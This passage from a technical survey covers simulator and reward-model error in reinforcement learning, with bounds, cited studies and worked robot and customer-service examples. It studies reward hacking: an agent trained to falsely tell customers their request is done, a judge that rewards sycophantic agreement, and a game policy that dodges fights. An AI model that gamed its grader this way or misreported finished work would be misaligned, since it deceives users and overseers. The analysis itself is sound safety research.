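In the first half of the data, each run stops with probability 1 − γ after every step, and the designer keeps only the last transition. The kept transitions then follow the policy's discounted occupancy exactly. Followed literally, this procedure takes an average of 100 real steps per kept transition in Example A.

For comparison, Ross and Bagnell first analyse a designer who collects data once and trains once. In our terms, the policy loss is then at most

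(C_chosen + C_best) × γ/(1 − γ)² × (average ε_P on the data) + δ

where C_chosen and C_best are the coverage constants of the chosen policy and the best policy, and δ is again the optimiser's shortfall in the simulator. They prove that this bound is tight. C_best is unavoidable, because nobody can expect to match a policy that spends most of its time where there is no data. C_chosen is the problem, because the designer can't know it before training and training tends to make it large.

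With repeated collection, C_chosen disappears. Half of each round's data comes from the current policy, and half from the exploration source. Twice the average error on that data is therefore the policy's own average error plus the exploration source's average error. The former bounds the gap of the current policy, and the latter, multiplied by C_best, bounds the gap of the best policy. On average over the rounds, the policy loss is at most

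2 × C_best × γ/(1 − γ)² × (average ε_P on each round's new data) + δ

where δ is now the average shortfall over the rounds. Each simulator is judged on the path of the policy trained in it, before the new data are used to refit it.

In the stumbling example, 10,000 new transitions would include 5,000 from the lunging gait and therefore about 1,500 stumbling steps, enough to estimate the real recovery probability of 10% to within about 1.5 percentage points. In the refitted simulator, the lunging gait would have a value of about 70 and the careful gait 80, so training would return to the careful gait. However, a real robot would have to stumble for about 1,500 steps to provide this data, which may be unacceptable for expensive hardware.

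The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, or one picked from it at random, but not necessarily the last one. Ross and Bagnell bound the last policy's loss only if the policies' occupancies stabilize, and they don't guarantee that this happens. The exploration source also has to cover the best policy well, or C_best will be large.

The method can't make the error small if no simulator of the designer's chosen type fits the data. Over many rounds, the average error approaches that of the best single simulator of that type. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee is that either the method finds good policies or no simulator of the chosen type has a low error on the combined data, in which case the designer needs a better type. This may happen with a physics engine whose links are perfectly rigid. With only one round of data collection, the designer might see a low error and still get a bad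 policy.

The 2018 framework by Luo and colleagues also alternates between collecting real data and training in simulation, and it guarantees that the policy's real-world value never falls from one round to the next. The guarantee assumes that one of the candidate simulators is exactly right, an assumption that Ross and Bagnell's analysis doesn't need.

Ross and Bagnell tested their method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. The tasks were to hover and to fly a circling manoeuvre with the nose pointing at the centre. They compared their method, which collects data repeatedly, with one-time fitting, using three exploration sources and 20 repetitions. Repeated collection did better with every source. In each hovering task, one-time fitting worked well with only one of the three sources. A third method, which used expert demonstrations only in the first round,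 improved at first and then stalled. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the missing exploration data, so they keep half of every round for exploration.

Repeated collection also repaired a much larger simulator. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) trained a policy for a battle game with ten heroes inside a learned simulator. With further training, the real win rate fell to almost zero within a few updates, while the simulated results kept improving. The policy was learning to avoid fights, and no measurement inside the simulator revealed it. The researchers then kept retraining the simulator on the policy's newest real games. They also penalised the policy for moving far from the version that had done best in real games, and replaced that version only when a new one beat it in fresh games. The final policy won 70% of its real games on one of the two sides.

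## Bounding the harm from wrong reward scores

A simulator can produce the right states and still score them wrongly. Designers run this risk with a reward model learned from human ratings, a language model that acts as a judge, or a simulated customer who praises too readily. If the transitions are right, only the reward term of the simulation lemma is left, and the policy loss is at most

2 ε_R/(1 − γ)

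plus any shortfall of the optimiser.

In Example A, an ε_R of 0.02 limits the loss to 4 points out of 100. The loss can reach this limit with just two gaits. Suppose one earns 0.74 per step in reality and the other 0.70, but the simulator scores both at 0.72. Training may pick the worse gait and lose 0.04 per step, or 4 points over the effective horizon. In Example B, where the bound has no horizon factor, the same ε_R limits the loss to 4 percentage points.

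Both guarantees require the reward error to be small everywhere. A pass-or-fail judge that always passes one kind of failed run has ε_R = 1, even if that kind of run almost never occurs. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reject this assumption in *Correlated Proxies* because, in many realistic cases, the designer's reward is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states. However, a designer can usually measure the average error on a sample of runs that people have also scored.

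### Low average error, large loss

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a low enough expected test error in the reward model guarantees a low worst-case policy loss. However, they also prove that for any fixed test error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can have that error and still lead training to a policy with a large loss. They call this an error-regret mismatch and attribute it mainly to training shifting the policy away from the data.

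A version of Example B shows how both results can hold. Suppose the simulated tools are perfect and the judge's only mistake is to pass runs in which the agent tells the customer the request is done without having done anything. The recordings come from an earlier policy that really passes 60% of the time and makes this false claim in 1 run out of 1,000, so the judge's error rate on the recordings is 0.1%. The best honest policy passes 80% of the time, and the agent can't tell whether an honest attempt has worked. A policy that always makes the false claim passes every time in the simulator, so training selects it. Its real pass rate is zero, so the policy loss is 80 percentage points.

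If the recordings stay the same but the judge improves, so that it passes a false claim only with probability q, its average error falls to q/1,000. False claims beat honest work in the simulator only if q is above 0.8, so an average error below 0.0008 removes the whole loss. This illustrates the reassuring result that, for fixed recordings, a small enough error prevents the loss. The other result appears when the error stays at 0.0008 but the recordings change, so that false claims occur in 8 runs out of 10,000. A judge that passes all of them has exactly this error, and the loss is back at 80 points. However low the error rate, one can choose recordings with so few false claims that a judge could pass them all without exceeding it.

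The coverage constant connects the two results. With correct transitions, the policy loss is at most

(C_chosen + C_best) × 1/(1 − γ) × (average reward error on the data) + δ

and in Example B the horizon factor again drops out. For the policy that always makes false claims, C_chosen is 1,000. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 points would take an average error of about 0.00005, or one wrong grade in 20,000. To use this bound, the designer has to know how small a share of the data falls on any behaviour that training might favour. That is hard to know for an exploit nobody has thought of. If people check 500 recorded runs, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains a false claim.

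Pessimistic training, which prefers policies whose lowest plausible score is high, relaxes the requirement on data coverage. In *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), the return lost by a policy that simply maximises the learned reward depends on how well the data cover all the policies that training could choose. With pessimistic training, the lost return depends only on how well the data cover the best policy, but pessimism is harder to implement.

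### Why a penalty for leaving the old policy doesn't solve it

Language-model developers usually add a penalty on the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. Fluri and colleagues show that similar mismatches persist under such regularisation. When the policy produces one output and receives one score, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the old probability of each output by e^(β × score) and rescales the results to sum to one. A larger β means a weaker penalty.

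Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a case where good outputs have a true score of 0 and bad ones −1, but the judge gives the bad ones a positive score. Suppose that score is 1 and the old policy produces a bad output 0.1% of the time. The judge's mean squared error on the old policy's outputs is then only 0.004. The new policy produces bad outputs 5% of the time at β = 4, 52% at β = 7 and 96% at β = 10. The penalty delays the failure as β rises, and the delay is longer when bad outputs are rarer under the old policy.

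They found the same pattern with a real language model. It answered trivia questions after a user had voiced belief in a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong on 3.1% of the questions before training and 37.7% after training at β = 4. They calculated the trained model's answers with the formula above instead of running the training, so the result isolates the effect of the judge.

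Their bound on the loss, including the penalty, is β/2 times a coverage factor times the variance of the judge's error on the outputs that people label. The coverage factor depends on which outputs the designer sends for labelling, so the researchers choose outputs to minimize its worst case. They select each output with probability proportional to the highest probability that training could give it under any plausible reward. In the trivia task, correcting the judge with 256 labels on the old model's own outputs left the error above 33%, while using 256 labels on outputs chosen by the new method reduced it to 2.1%. The method assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge's, which the researchers concede a designer typically can't verify.

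A KL penalty is weaker still when scores have no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the old policy produces an output with an error of 1,000 once in a billion times. Raising that frequency to once in a thousand adds about 1 to the average score, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.013. With larger errors, the same gain can require even less divergence, so the score can rise without limit while real quality stays the same. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises real quality. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed.

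Keeping scores between 0 and 1, as both running examples do, prevents this unlimited version. That is a good reason to clip rewards, but it doesn't prevent the false claims in Example B, where the judge's error was never larger than 1.

### A guarantee from correlation with a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy the designer already trusts, such as a model of ordinary human driving. They assume only that the designer's proxy reward is correlated with the true reward over the states and actions this policy visits. Elsewhere the proxy may be arbitrarily wrong.

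To derive their bound, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. Call the true reward on this scale z and the proxy z_sim. Over the base policy's occupancy d_base, both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is r. The combination z_sim − r z has variance 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r². Moving to a new policy with occupancy d changes the average of this combination by

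Σ (d − d_base)(z_sim − r z) = proxy gain − r × real gain

where a gain is the new policy's average reward per step minus the base policy's, in standard deviations. The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy has moved:

χ² = Σ (d − d_base)²/d_base

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change can't exceed the square root of the variance times χ². Rearranging gives

real gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))/r

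With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and χ² = 1, the real gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. With the same r and proxy gain, the guaranteed gain falls to zero at χ² = 1/0.36 ≈ 2.78.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharper version:

real gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

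For r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the two bounds compare as follows.

| χ² | Real gain guaranteed by the first bound | Real gain guaranteed by the sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

A proxy gain of 1 requires a χ² of at least 1. At that minimum, the policy has moved only in ways that the proxy rewards, so the real gain equals the correlation, 0.8. Any further movement adds nothing to the proxy gain and may reduce the real return. Both bounds reach zero at the same χ², so the sharper one doesn't let the policy move any further while still guaranteeing a real gain.

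The designer can put a lower bound on r using the reward model's test error. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error under the base policy is at most a share ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. For example, an error of 20% of the variance gives r ≥ 0.8. The test data must come from the base policy, and the true rewards must come from people or another reliable source.

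Even a very high correlation between the proxy and the real reward doesn't rule out a large real loss if the new policy moves far enough from the earlier one. In the false-claims example, the judge's correlation with the truth on the earlier policy's runs is 0.998. For the policy that always makes false claims, χ² is 999. The proxy gain is 0.81 standard deviations, and the sharper bound allows a real change as low as −1.22. The real pass rate falls from 60% to zero, which is exactly −1.22 standard deviations.

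The bound compares the new policy with the base policy rather than the best one, so it limits the policy loss only if the base policy is known to be good. Suppose the true reward in Example A has a standard deviation of 0.1 per step under a trusted gait. A guaranteed gain of 0.5 standard deviations is then 5 points of return. If the trusted gait is at most 8 points below the best possible gait, the new one is at most 3 points below. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct environments where the bound is at or below zero for every policy, even though some policy improves on the base policy in both rewards. A designer who insists on a positive guarantee would then have to keep the base policy.

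### Penalising where the policy goes

The bound suggests training on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². This penalty applies to the states and actions the policy visits, whereas the usual KL penalty applies to the choice of action in each state. Small changes in action can add up over many steps. In a diabetes simulator whose proxy reward counted the cost of treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties on action choices alone can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, but generally not for an agent that works through many steps with tools.

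The penalties were tested in five environments, including traffic control, the insulin task and language-model training. Without a penalty, the trained policy had a lower true reward than the base policy in all five. In the traffic task, where the proxy was average speed, the controlled cars blocked the motorway on-ramps, which let the cars already on the motorway drive faster. In the insulin task, the true reward (in thousands) was −72.6 for the base policy, −599 without a penalty, −73.4 with the best penalty on action choices and −47.6 with the χ² penalty on state-action occupancy. A policy trained directly on the true reward reached −43.4.

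These results are somewhat optimistic because the table reports each method at its best penalty strength, and picking that strength requires the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng make this objection and add that nobody has a principled way to choose r when it's unknown. They also found that policies trained with the χ² penalty still visited states the base policy never reached, where the divergence should be infinite, because the program estimating the divergence had been trained too little. A designer who relies on the bound therefore needs an accurate estimate of χ², which is hardest to get in the rare states that matter most.

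### Goodhart's law and when to stop training

The false-claims policy was bad from the moment training chose it. Often, though, the real return first rises with the proxy and only later falls. Goodhart's law describes this pattern, in which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it geometrically for Markov decision processes with correct transitions.

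A policy's occupancy is a point in a space with one coordinate for each state-action pair, and the points that policies can reach form a convex region with flat faces. A policy's return is the sum of occupancy times reward, so each reward function defines a direction in which its return rises at a constant rate. Training on the proxy reward moves the occupancy in the proxy's direction, which also raises the real return as long as the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face of the region, it has to continue along that face, and the new direction may lower the real return.

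Suppose θ is 45 degrees and both rewards have length 1. Each unit of movement in the proxy's direction raises the proxy return by 1 and the real return by 0.71. The path then reaches a face and follows it at 82 degrees to the proxy. The proxy return still rises by 0.14 per unit, but the real return can fall by 0.6. A designer who watches only the simulated score sees only that progress has slowed.

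The slowdown is what the stopping rule uses. If the path runs at an angle φ to the proxy, the angle between the path and the true reward can be as large as φ + θ. The real return is sure not to fall only if that sum is at most 90 degrees, which means that cos φ is at least sin θ. Cos φ is the proxy gain per unit of distance, divided by the length of the proxy's reward vector. The designer should therefore stop when

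proxy gain per unit of occupancy distance < sin θ × length of the proxy reward

The length includes only the part of the reward that makes returns differ between policies. In the example the threshold is 0.71, so training continues along the first stretch, where the gain per unit of distance is 1, and stops at the face. If the gain per unit of distance never rises during training, this stopping point has the highest worst-case real return of any point on the path, where the worst case is taken over all true rewards within θ of the proxy.

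Karwowski and colleagues also bound the loss at the end of such a path. For rewards of length 1, the policy loss is at most the width of the region minus the distance travelled times cos θ. Before the first turn, this holds because the best policy can beat the starting policy by at most the width, and a straight path in the proxy's direction has already gained cos θ in real return per unit travelled. After a turn, the real gain per unit can be smaller, so this argument no longer applies. The bound is loose. For a path half as long as the width, the bound is 0.65 of the width when θ is 45 degrees and 0.51 when θ is 10 degrees.

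In experiments that trained policies on imperfect rewards in small grid worlds, random environments and decision trees, the real return rose and then fell 19.3% of the time. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as the return could start to fall under any one reward within θ of the imperfect one, even though the return would still rise under most of the others.

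The rule also needs an upper limit on θ, and if the designer sets it too low, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Estimating θ is harder than estimating r because θ depends on the rewards at all state-action pairs, including those the trusted policy never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues need the true reward only at state-action pairs the base policy visits, but their guarantee weakens as the new policy moves away from the base policy.

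## Choosing what the simulator should get right

A designer with limited data and a simulator of limited size can't make every error small, so they have to choose which errors to reduce. The bounds so far give little help with this choice because they depend on how large an error is and where it occurs, but mostly not on what the error is about.

### Two simulators with opposite faults

Suppose the designer in Example A can choose between two simulators, both with correct rewards. The robot's camera also shows a signal lamp on the wall that changes colour at every step but affects neither the robot's movement nor its reward. One simulator models the robot perfectly but always predicts that the lamp will keep its colour. It therefore never predicts the whole next state correctly, so its ε_P is 1.

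The other simulator gets the lamp right but wrongly gives the robot a 1% chance, at each step of its brisk gait, of slipping and never getting up. The real robot never slips. The brisk gait earns 1 per step, so it is worth 100 in reality but only 50.3 in this simulator. A slow shuffle earns 0.51 per step and never causes a fall in reality or in the simulator, so it is worth 51 in both, and training picks it over the brisk gait.

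| | Lamp simulator | Slip simulator |
|---|---|---|
| ε_P | 1 | 0.01 |
| Lemma's bound on the evaluation gap | 9,900 (vacuous) | 99 |
| True gap of the brisk gait | 0 | 49.7 |
| Policy loss | 0 | 49 |

The slip simulator predicts far better by any ordinary measure, but using it halves the designer's return. Testing the shuffle on the real robot would not reveal this loss, because the shuffle earns exactly the 51 points that the simulator predicted.

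The simulation lemma is consistent with both columns because it only gives an upper bound. A small one-step error guarantees a small gap, but a large error doesn't imply a large gap. The exact equation for the gap multiplies each misplaced probability by the simulated value of the state that receives it. Red and green states are worth the same, so misplacing all the probability between them adds nothing to the gap. In the slip simulator, 1% of the probability moves from a state worth 50.3 to one worth 0. This lowers the expected value by about half a point per step, or 49.7 points over the effective horizon. The lemma loses these state values when it replaces them with the largest possible difference between them.

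The lamp simulator is harmless only for policies that ignore the lamp. A policy that walks while the lamp is red and stands still while it is green earns about 50 in reality, but 100 in the simulator if the lamp starts red. Training in that simulator also never includes a colour change, so a neural network could react to one in any way. The designer can avoid both problems by removing the lamp from the policy's inputs.

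Example B has the same two kinds of error. If the real tool replies "Cancelled" and the simulated one replies "Your booking is cancelled", the TV distance is 1, but an agent that understands both replies loses nothing. Confirming a cancellation that never happened is much more serious, even if the simulator does it only 1% of the time. Likelihood scores for text depend heavily on wording, so the worse simulator can score higher.

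### The experiments that named the problem

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Designers fit the simulator to maximise the likelihood of recorded transitions, then use it to maximise reward, and success at one doesn't ensure success at the other. The researchers trained 1,000 neural-network simulators of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of the half-cheetah, a two-legged running figure. A controller used each simulator to try out action sequences and choose the best, and the researchers compared the controller's reward with the simulator's likelihood.

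Simulators that assigned higher likelihood to recordings of expert behaviour tended to lead to higher return, but likelihood on data spread over the whole state space had no clear relationship with return. The coverage constant would lead us to expect this, since expert recordings measure the error where a good controller goes and the broader data mostly measure it elsewhere.

Likelihood was also a poor guide to when to stop training. In the cart-pole task, reward and validation score reached their best values at very different points in training. Some simulators were already producing worse control while their prediction error was still slowly falling after 500 passes through the data.

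The researchers then tried to make a simulator worse for control without making it less accurate. They took a cart-pole simulator with which the controller earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. They searched for changes that lowered the reward, with a large penalty for any drop in likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood improved slightly. The planned actions looked much the same as before except around step 25, when a small change in the prediction altered the controller's choice.

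This test used only five trials, and it doesn't establish how often ordinary training produces such a simulator. But it does show that high likelihood doesn't guarantee good control. A policy trained for a long time inside a simulator could run into the same kind of flaw even if nobody planted it.

### Realistic video and useful predictions

Many recent simulators generate video of what a robot would see after an action. A video can look convincing and still show the wrong consequences. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested such simulators by using them to choose actions. An agent proposed several plans, the simulator generated a video of each, and the agent carried out the plan with the best predicted outcome.

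In one task, an agent had to move around a building to identify a partly hidden object. The agent succeeded in 50.3% of episodes without a simulator and 58.3% with Wan2.1, a general video generator. Further training Wan2.1 on recordings of actions and the views that followed them raised success to 62.6%. Across the simulators tested, visual quality predicted success only weakly. Controllability, meaning how closely the video followed the intended action, predicted it better.

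Zhang and colleagues scored visual quality with programs trained to predict human preferences, which never compare the video with what really happened. They scored controllability by the similarity between predicted and real views. Their result therefore favours accuracy about the effects of actions over attractive pictures. The benefit was much smaller in robot manipulation, where the best simulator raised success only from 44.5% to 46.5%, probably because contact between objects is harder to predict than a change of viewpoint.

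In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between appearance and usefulness across 14 simulators. Its successor, *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), also compares simulators on predicting touch. The researchers extended three video simulators to predict the readings of a robot's touch sensors, and trained a separate program for each to turn its predictions into actions. The robot's task was to plug in an HDMI cable.

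| Simulator | Structural similarity of touch predictions | Peak signal-to-noise ratio | Timing of contact captured | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 0.746 | 21.26 | 97.2% | 100% |
| Vidar | 0.278 | 13.97 | 95.3% | 70% |
| Genie Envisioner | 0.456 | 13.36 | 87.6% | 0% |

Genie Envisioner's touch predictions had much higher structural similarity to the real readings than Vidar's, but Genie Envisioner never succeeded. Jin and colleagues suggest that success depends on whether a simulator preserves the timing and force of contact.

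Much like the cart-pole attack, this comparison is a counterexample to one accuracy measure in one task, and it is weak evidence for a general rule. Each success rate comes from ten trials, and the best simulator on structural similarity was also the best at the task. The other standard image measure, the signal-to-noise ratio, ranks all three simulators in the order of their success. In a second task, lifting a bottle, all three failed every time, while a robot controller that used no simulator succeeded in 80% of trials.

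### Weighting errors by their effect on value

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews 46 papers that propose remedies. The simplest remedies keep the likelihood loss but give more weight to the transitions that matter. Lambert and colleagues did this for transitions near an expert's path. With small data sets this improved control of the cart-pole, but with larger ones the results became more variable. Data too close to the path also made the controller worse, because the simulator couldn't handle small deviations. The method requires knowing the best path in advance, which a designer usually doesn't.

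Other methods weight each transition by the ratio of the current policy's occupancy of its state-action pair to that pair's share of the recordings. For the lunging gait, which stumbled 300 times as often as the recorded gait, stumbling steps would get a weight of 300. The designer would still have only about ten recorded stumbling steps to learn from. The weights also don't distinguish between kinds of error, so a simulator could still use most of its capacity on the lamp.

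Value-aware losses deal with the lamp directly. For a chosen value function V, they measure the error at a state-action pair by

| Σ (P_sim(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)) V(s′) |

This is the transition part of the exact equation for the gap, apart from the factor γ. If V is the real value function of the brisk gait, the lamp simulator's error is 0 and the slip simulator's is 0.01 × 100 = 1 point at every step. In practice the loss is the squared difference between V at the recorded next state and the average of V over the simulator's predicted next states. For a fixed V, real randomness adds the same amount to every simulator's loss, as entropy does to the likelihood loss, so it doesn't affect which simulator has the lowest loss.

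The designer has to choose V without knowing the real value function of the final policy. Farahmand and colleagues, who proposed the loss in 2017, trained the simulator against the worst V in a set of candidates. If the set contains every function with values from 0 to 100, the worst error is 100 times the TV distance, and errors about the lamp count as much as before. If the set contains only functions that change gradually with the state, the worst error is a multiple of the Wasserstein distance, which still includes errors about the lamp. Those errors drop out only if no function in the set depends on the lamp.

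A later approach uses the current estimate of the value function. This can go badly wrong early in training, when the estimate is poor. The simulator may learn to predict a state that has never occurred but happens to have the right estimated value. One remedy looks only at how the estimate changes near the real next state. It weights the error in each coordinate of the state:

loss = Σᵢ (∂V/∂sᵢ)² × (predicted sᵢ − real sᵢ)²

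Suppose the value changes by 10 points per degree of knee angle and doesn't depend on the lamp's brightness. A prediction is off by 0.1 degrees in knee angle and 30 units in brightness. The ordinary squared error is 0.1² + 30² = 900.01, nearly all from the lamp. The weighted error multiplies each error by the value's change per unit before squaring, which gives (10 × 0.1)² + (0 × 30)² = 1, all from the knee.

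In the experiments that Wei and colleagues review, the gradient-weighted loss did better than maximum likelihood when the simulator's network was too small to fit everything, or when the researchers added irrelevant variables to the state. With large networks, the two losses led to similar results. A related loss, which trains the simulator to reproduce the direction in which training would change the policy, did better than maximum likelihood in a simple linear control problem with irrelevant variables, but worse without them. In harder control tasks, it only matched maximum likelihood, with or without irrelevant variables.

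### Asking only for the same values

A more radical approach drops the requirement to predict the next state. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same Bellman updates. For every policy π in the one set, every function v in the other and every state s, the quantity

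E[R(s, a) + γ v(s′)], with a drawn from π

has to be the same in both models.

For example, suppose that after a certain movement the real robot always ends up limping, which is worth 50 points. In the simulator it falls half the time, which is worth 0, and otherwise walks perfectly, which is worth 100. The simulator never predicts limping, so the TV distance is 1. But the expected value is 50 in both, so the simulator and the real robot are equivalent for this value function.

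Requiring the simulator to match the averages of more functions removes such coincidences. Let a second function be 1 for a fallen robot and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0 in reality and 0.5 in the simulator, so the simulator no longer matches. Probabilities must also sum to one, so there are now three equations for three unknown probabilities. Their only solution gives limping a probability of 1.

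Grimm and colleagues prove a general version, which gives a rate at which the choice narrows. Suppose the rewards are known and the environment has S states and A actions. If the designer requires equivalence for m policies and k functions, none of them redundant, then the number of free parameters left in the transition model is at most

S × (S × A − m × k)

With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the transition model has 9.99 million free parameters. Ten policies are enough to cover every action. With those ten policies and 500 functions, at most 5 million parameters remain free. With 1,000 functions, none do, and only the true transition model qualifies.

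The value equivalence principle is useful when the designer's type of simulator can't represent the true environment but can get the relevant values right. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood may then choose a simulator with wrong values even though one with exactly right values is available. In experiments that Wei and colleagues report, value equivalence did much better than maximum likelihood on two small grid tasks and the cart-pole when the simulator's capacity was severely limited.

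This definition rules out more simulators than planning requires, because most functions aren't the value function of any policy. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires only that the simulator give every policy in the set its true value function. Many simulators can meet this requirement even when the set contains all policies, and the best policy in any of them is also the best policy in reality. The designer needs to check only the policies that don't choose actions at random, but can't safely leave any of those out, because the omitted one might be the only optimal policy.

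Such a simulator is trained by applying its Bellman update one or more times to a policy's real value function and penalising any change. This requires real value functions, which are hard to estimate. Grimm and colleagues show that MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi, already minimises an upper bound on this kind of loss under mild assumptions.

The guarantee assumes exact equality. If the values are only approximately right, the policy loss is at most twice the largest evaluation gap, as before.

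Value equivalence is guaranteed only for the task and aim the designer used to compute the values. In the limping example, suppose a new task pays 1 per step for staying off the ground, whether the robot limps or walks well. The movement is then worth 100 in reality and 50 in the simulator. Even on the original task, the simulator is wrong for a designer who wants to avoid disasters, because it predicts a 50% chance of earning nothing while the real robot always earns 50. Matching expected values doesn't constrain the spread of returns. Dann and colleagues count it as an advantage that random rewards can be replaced with their averages, but this is an advantage only if the designer cares only about the average.

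### One objective for the simulator and the policy

Another remedy trains the simulator and the policy to maximise the same quantity. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, derive a lower limit on the logarithm of a policy's real return. It is the policy's discounted return in the simulator, with each reward r replaced by

(1 − γ) log r + log(P(s′ | s, a)/P_sim(s′ | s, a)) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ)

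The log probability ratio penalises transitions that are more likely in the simulator than in reality. The lower bound on return holds for any simulator and policy, so improving either one raises the guaranteed return.

If the simulator is perfect and a policy earns 0.7 at every step in Example A, the limit is log 70, the exact log of the return. If the log ratio instead averages −0.001 per step, the KL divergence of the simulated transitions from the real ones is 0.001. Over the effective horizon, this subtracts 0.1 from the logarithm, and the guaranteed return falls from 70 to 63.3. At a divergence of 0.01, the guaranteed return is 25.8. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.001 implies a TV distance of up to 0.022. Even if that limit held for every state and action, Lobel and Parr's bound would guarantee a return of only about 1.

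In the slip simulator, the brisk gait produces falls that can't happen in reality. The log ratio is then minus infinity, so a policy trained on this objective would still choose the shuffle. But the objective also trains the simulator, and removing the slip raises the limit for the brisk gait to log 100, so training the policy and simulator together can reach the best result. The objective is too harsh on the lamp simulator. Its lamp colours are also impossible in reality, so every policy gets a limit of minus infinity until the designer corrects the lamp or removes it from the state.

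Eysenbach and colleagues show that, if there are no limits on what the simulator can represent, the simulator that maximises this objective weights each run's real probability by its return, so it isn't the most accurate one. Suppose a policy's real runs earn 90 half the time and 10 otherwise. The optimal simulator makes the good runs 90% likely, which raises the average simulated return from 50 to 82. The log ratio corrects for this, since both log 90 + log(0.5/0.9) and log 10 + log(0.5/0.1) equal log 50. The optimism may help training find rare successes, but a designer who reads the simulated return without the correction will overestimate the policy's return by 32 points.

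In practice the designer doesn't know the real probabilities, so Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier much like the critic described earlier. The guarantee holds only if that classifier is as good as possible. The rewards must also be positive, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so even a fallen robot must receive a small positive reward. The algorithm they tested departs from the theory in several ways, but it was competitive with earlier methods and better on some tasks where rewards are hard to find.

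### Training the simulator against its worst policy

Dann and colleagues argue that a simulator should be hard to exploit. They choose the simulator that minimises the largest evaluation gap of any policy:

minimise over simulators [ maximise over policies | V_sim(π) − V(π) | ]

The lamp does not affect this objective as long as the policies ignore it. Dann and colleagues give a similar example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static is perfect for their purpose, although it fails to predict most of what a camera would record.

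Finding the worst policy directly would require the real value of every candidate. Dann and colleagues replace this search with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which they call the Error-MDP. It has the same states, actions and real transitions as the environment, but its reward is the simulator's one-step error at the current state and action, measured as a Wasserstein distance. If the simulated value of the next state changes by at most L per unit of distance, the exact equation for the gap gives

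largest gap ≤ γ × L × (best return in the Error-MDP)

In the stumbling example, the simulator misplaced half the probability whenever the robot was stumbling. If we set the distance between walking and stumbling to 1, the Error-MDP gives a reward of 0.5 for every stumbling step and 0 otherwise. The careful gait's return in the Error-MDP is 0.05, and the lunging gait's is 15. With L = 1.54, the difference in simulated value found earlier, the lunging gait's gap is at most 0.99 × 1.54 × 15, or about 23, which is close to its true gap.

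The theorem gives only an upper bound, although Dann and colleagues call this relationship a duality, and the policy that earns most in the Error-MDP need not have the largest gap. Suppose several gaits all earn 1 per walking step but stumble at different rates. A gait that stumbles at every opportunity earns about 45 in the Error-MDP and has a gap of 28 points. One that stumbles on 26% of its walking steps earns only 35 there but has a gap of 40. The Error-MDP also rewards errors that don't matter, because its reward covers the whole state. If the simulator left out the television's static, a policy could earn a lot by standing in front of the television.

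In each round of the algorithm, a critic estimates where the simulator is wrong, the simulator trains to reduce that error, and a data-collecting policy goes where the estimated error is high. Ross and Bagnell's method also collects new data in each round, but half of it comes from the policy that scores best in the simulator. The Error-MDP policy looks for errors whether or not they lead to high scores. It can find a dangerous region before training exploits it, but it may also run real trials of gaits that no designer would use.

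Dann and colleagues tested the approach on five control tasks in which sudden changes, such as a foot touching the ground, make parts of the state space hard to predict. The initial data contained few examples from these sensitive regions. Their simulator's error in those regions was 1.55 to 2.20 times smaller than that of a simulator fitted to the data by maximum likelihood. On the pendulum, the error in the sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, while the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076, a trade a designer might want to make. In the other four tasks, both errors fell.

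In a second experiment, the researchers gave each method a million steps in the target environment to build a simulator. They then trained a new policy entirely inside each simulator and tested it in the target environment. Policies trained in their simulator came close to the best possible return in all four tasks. Policies trained in the baseline simulator worked for keeping a pole balanced but did not achieve meaningful returns in the other three tasks.

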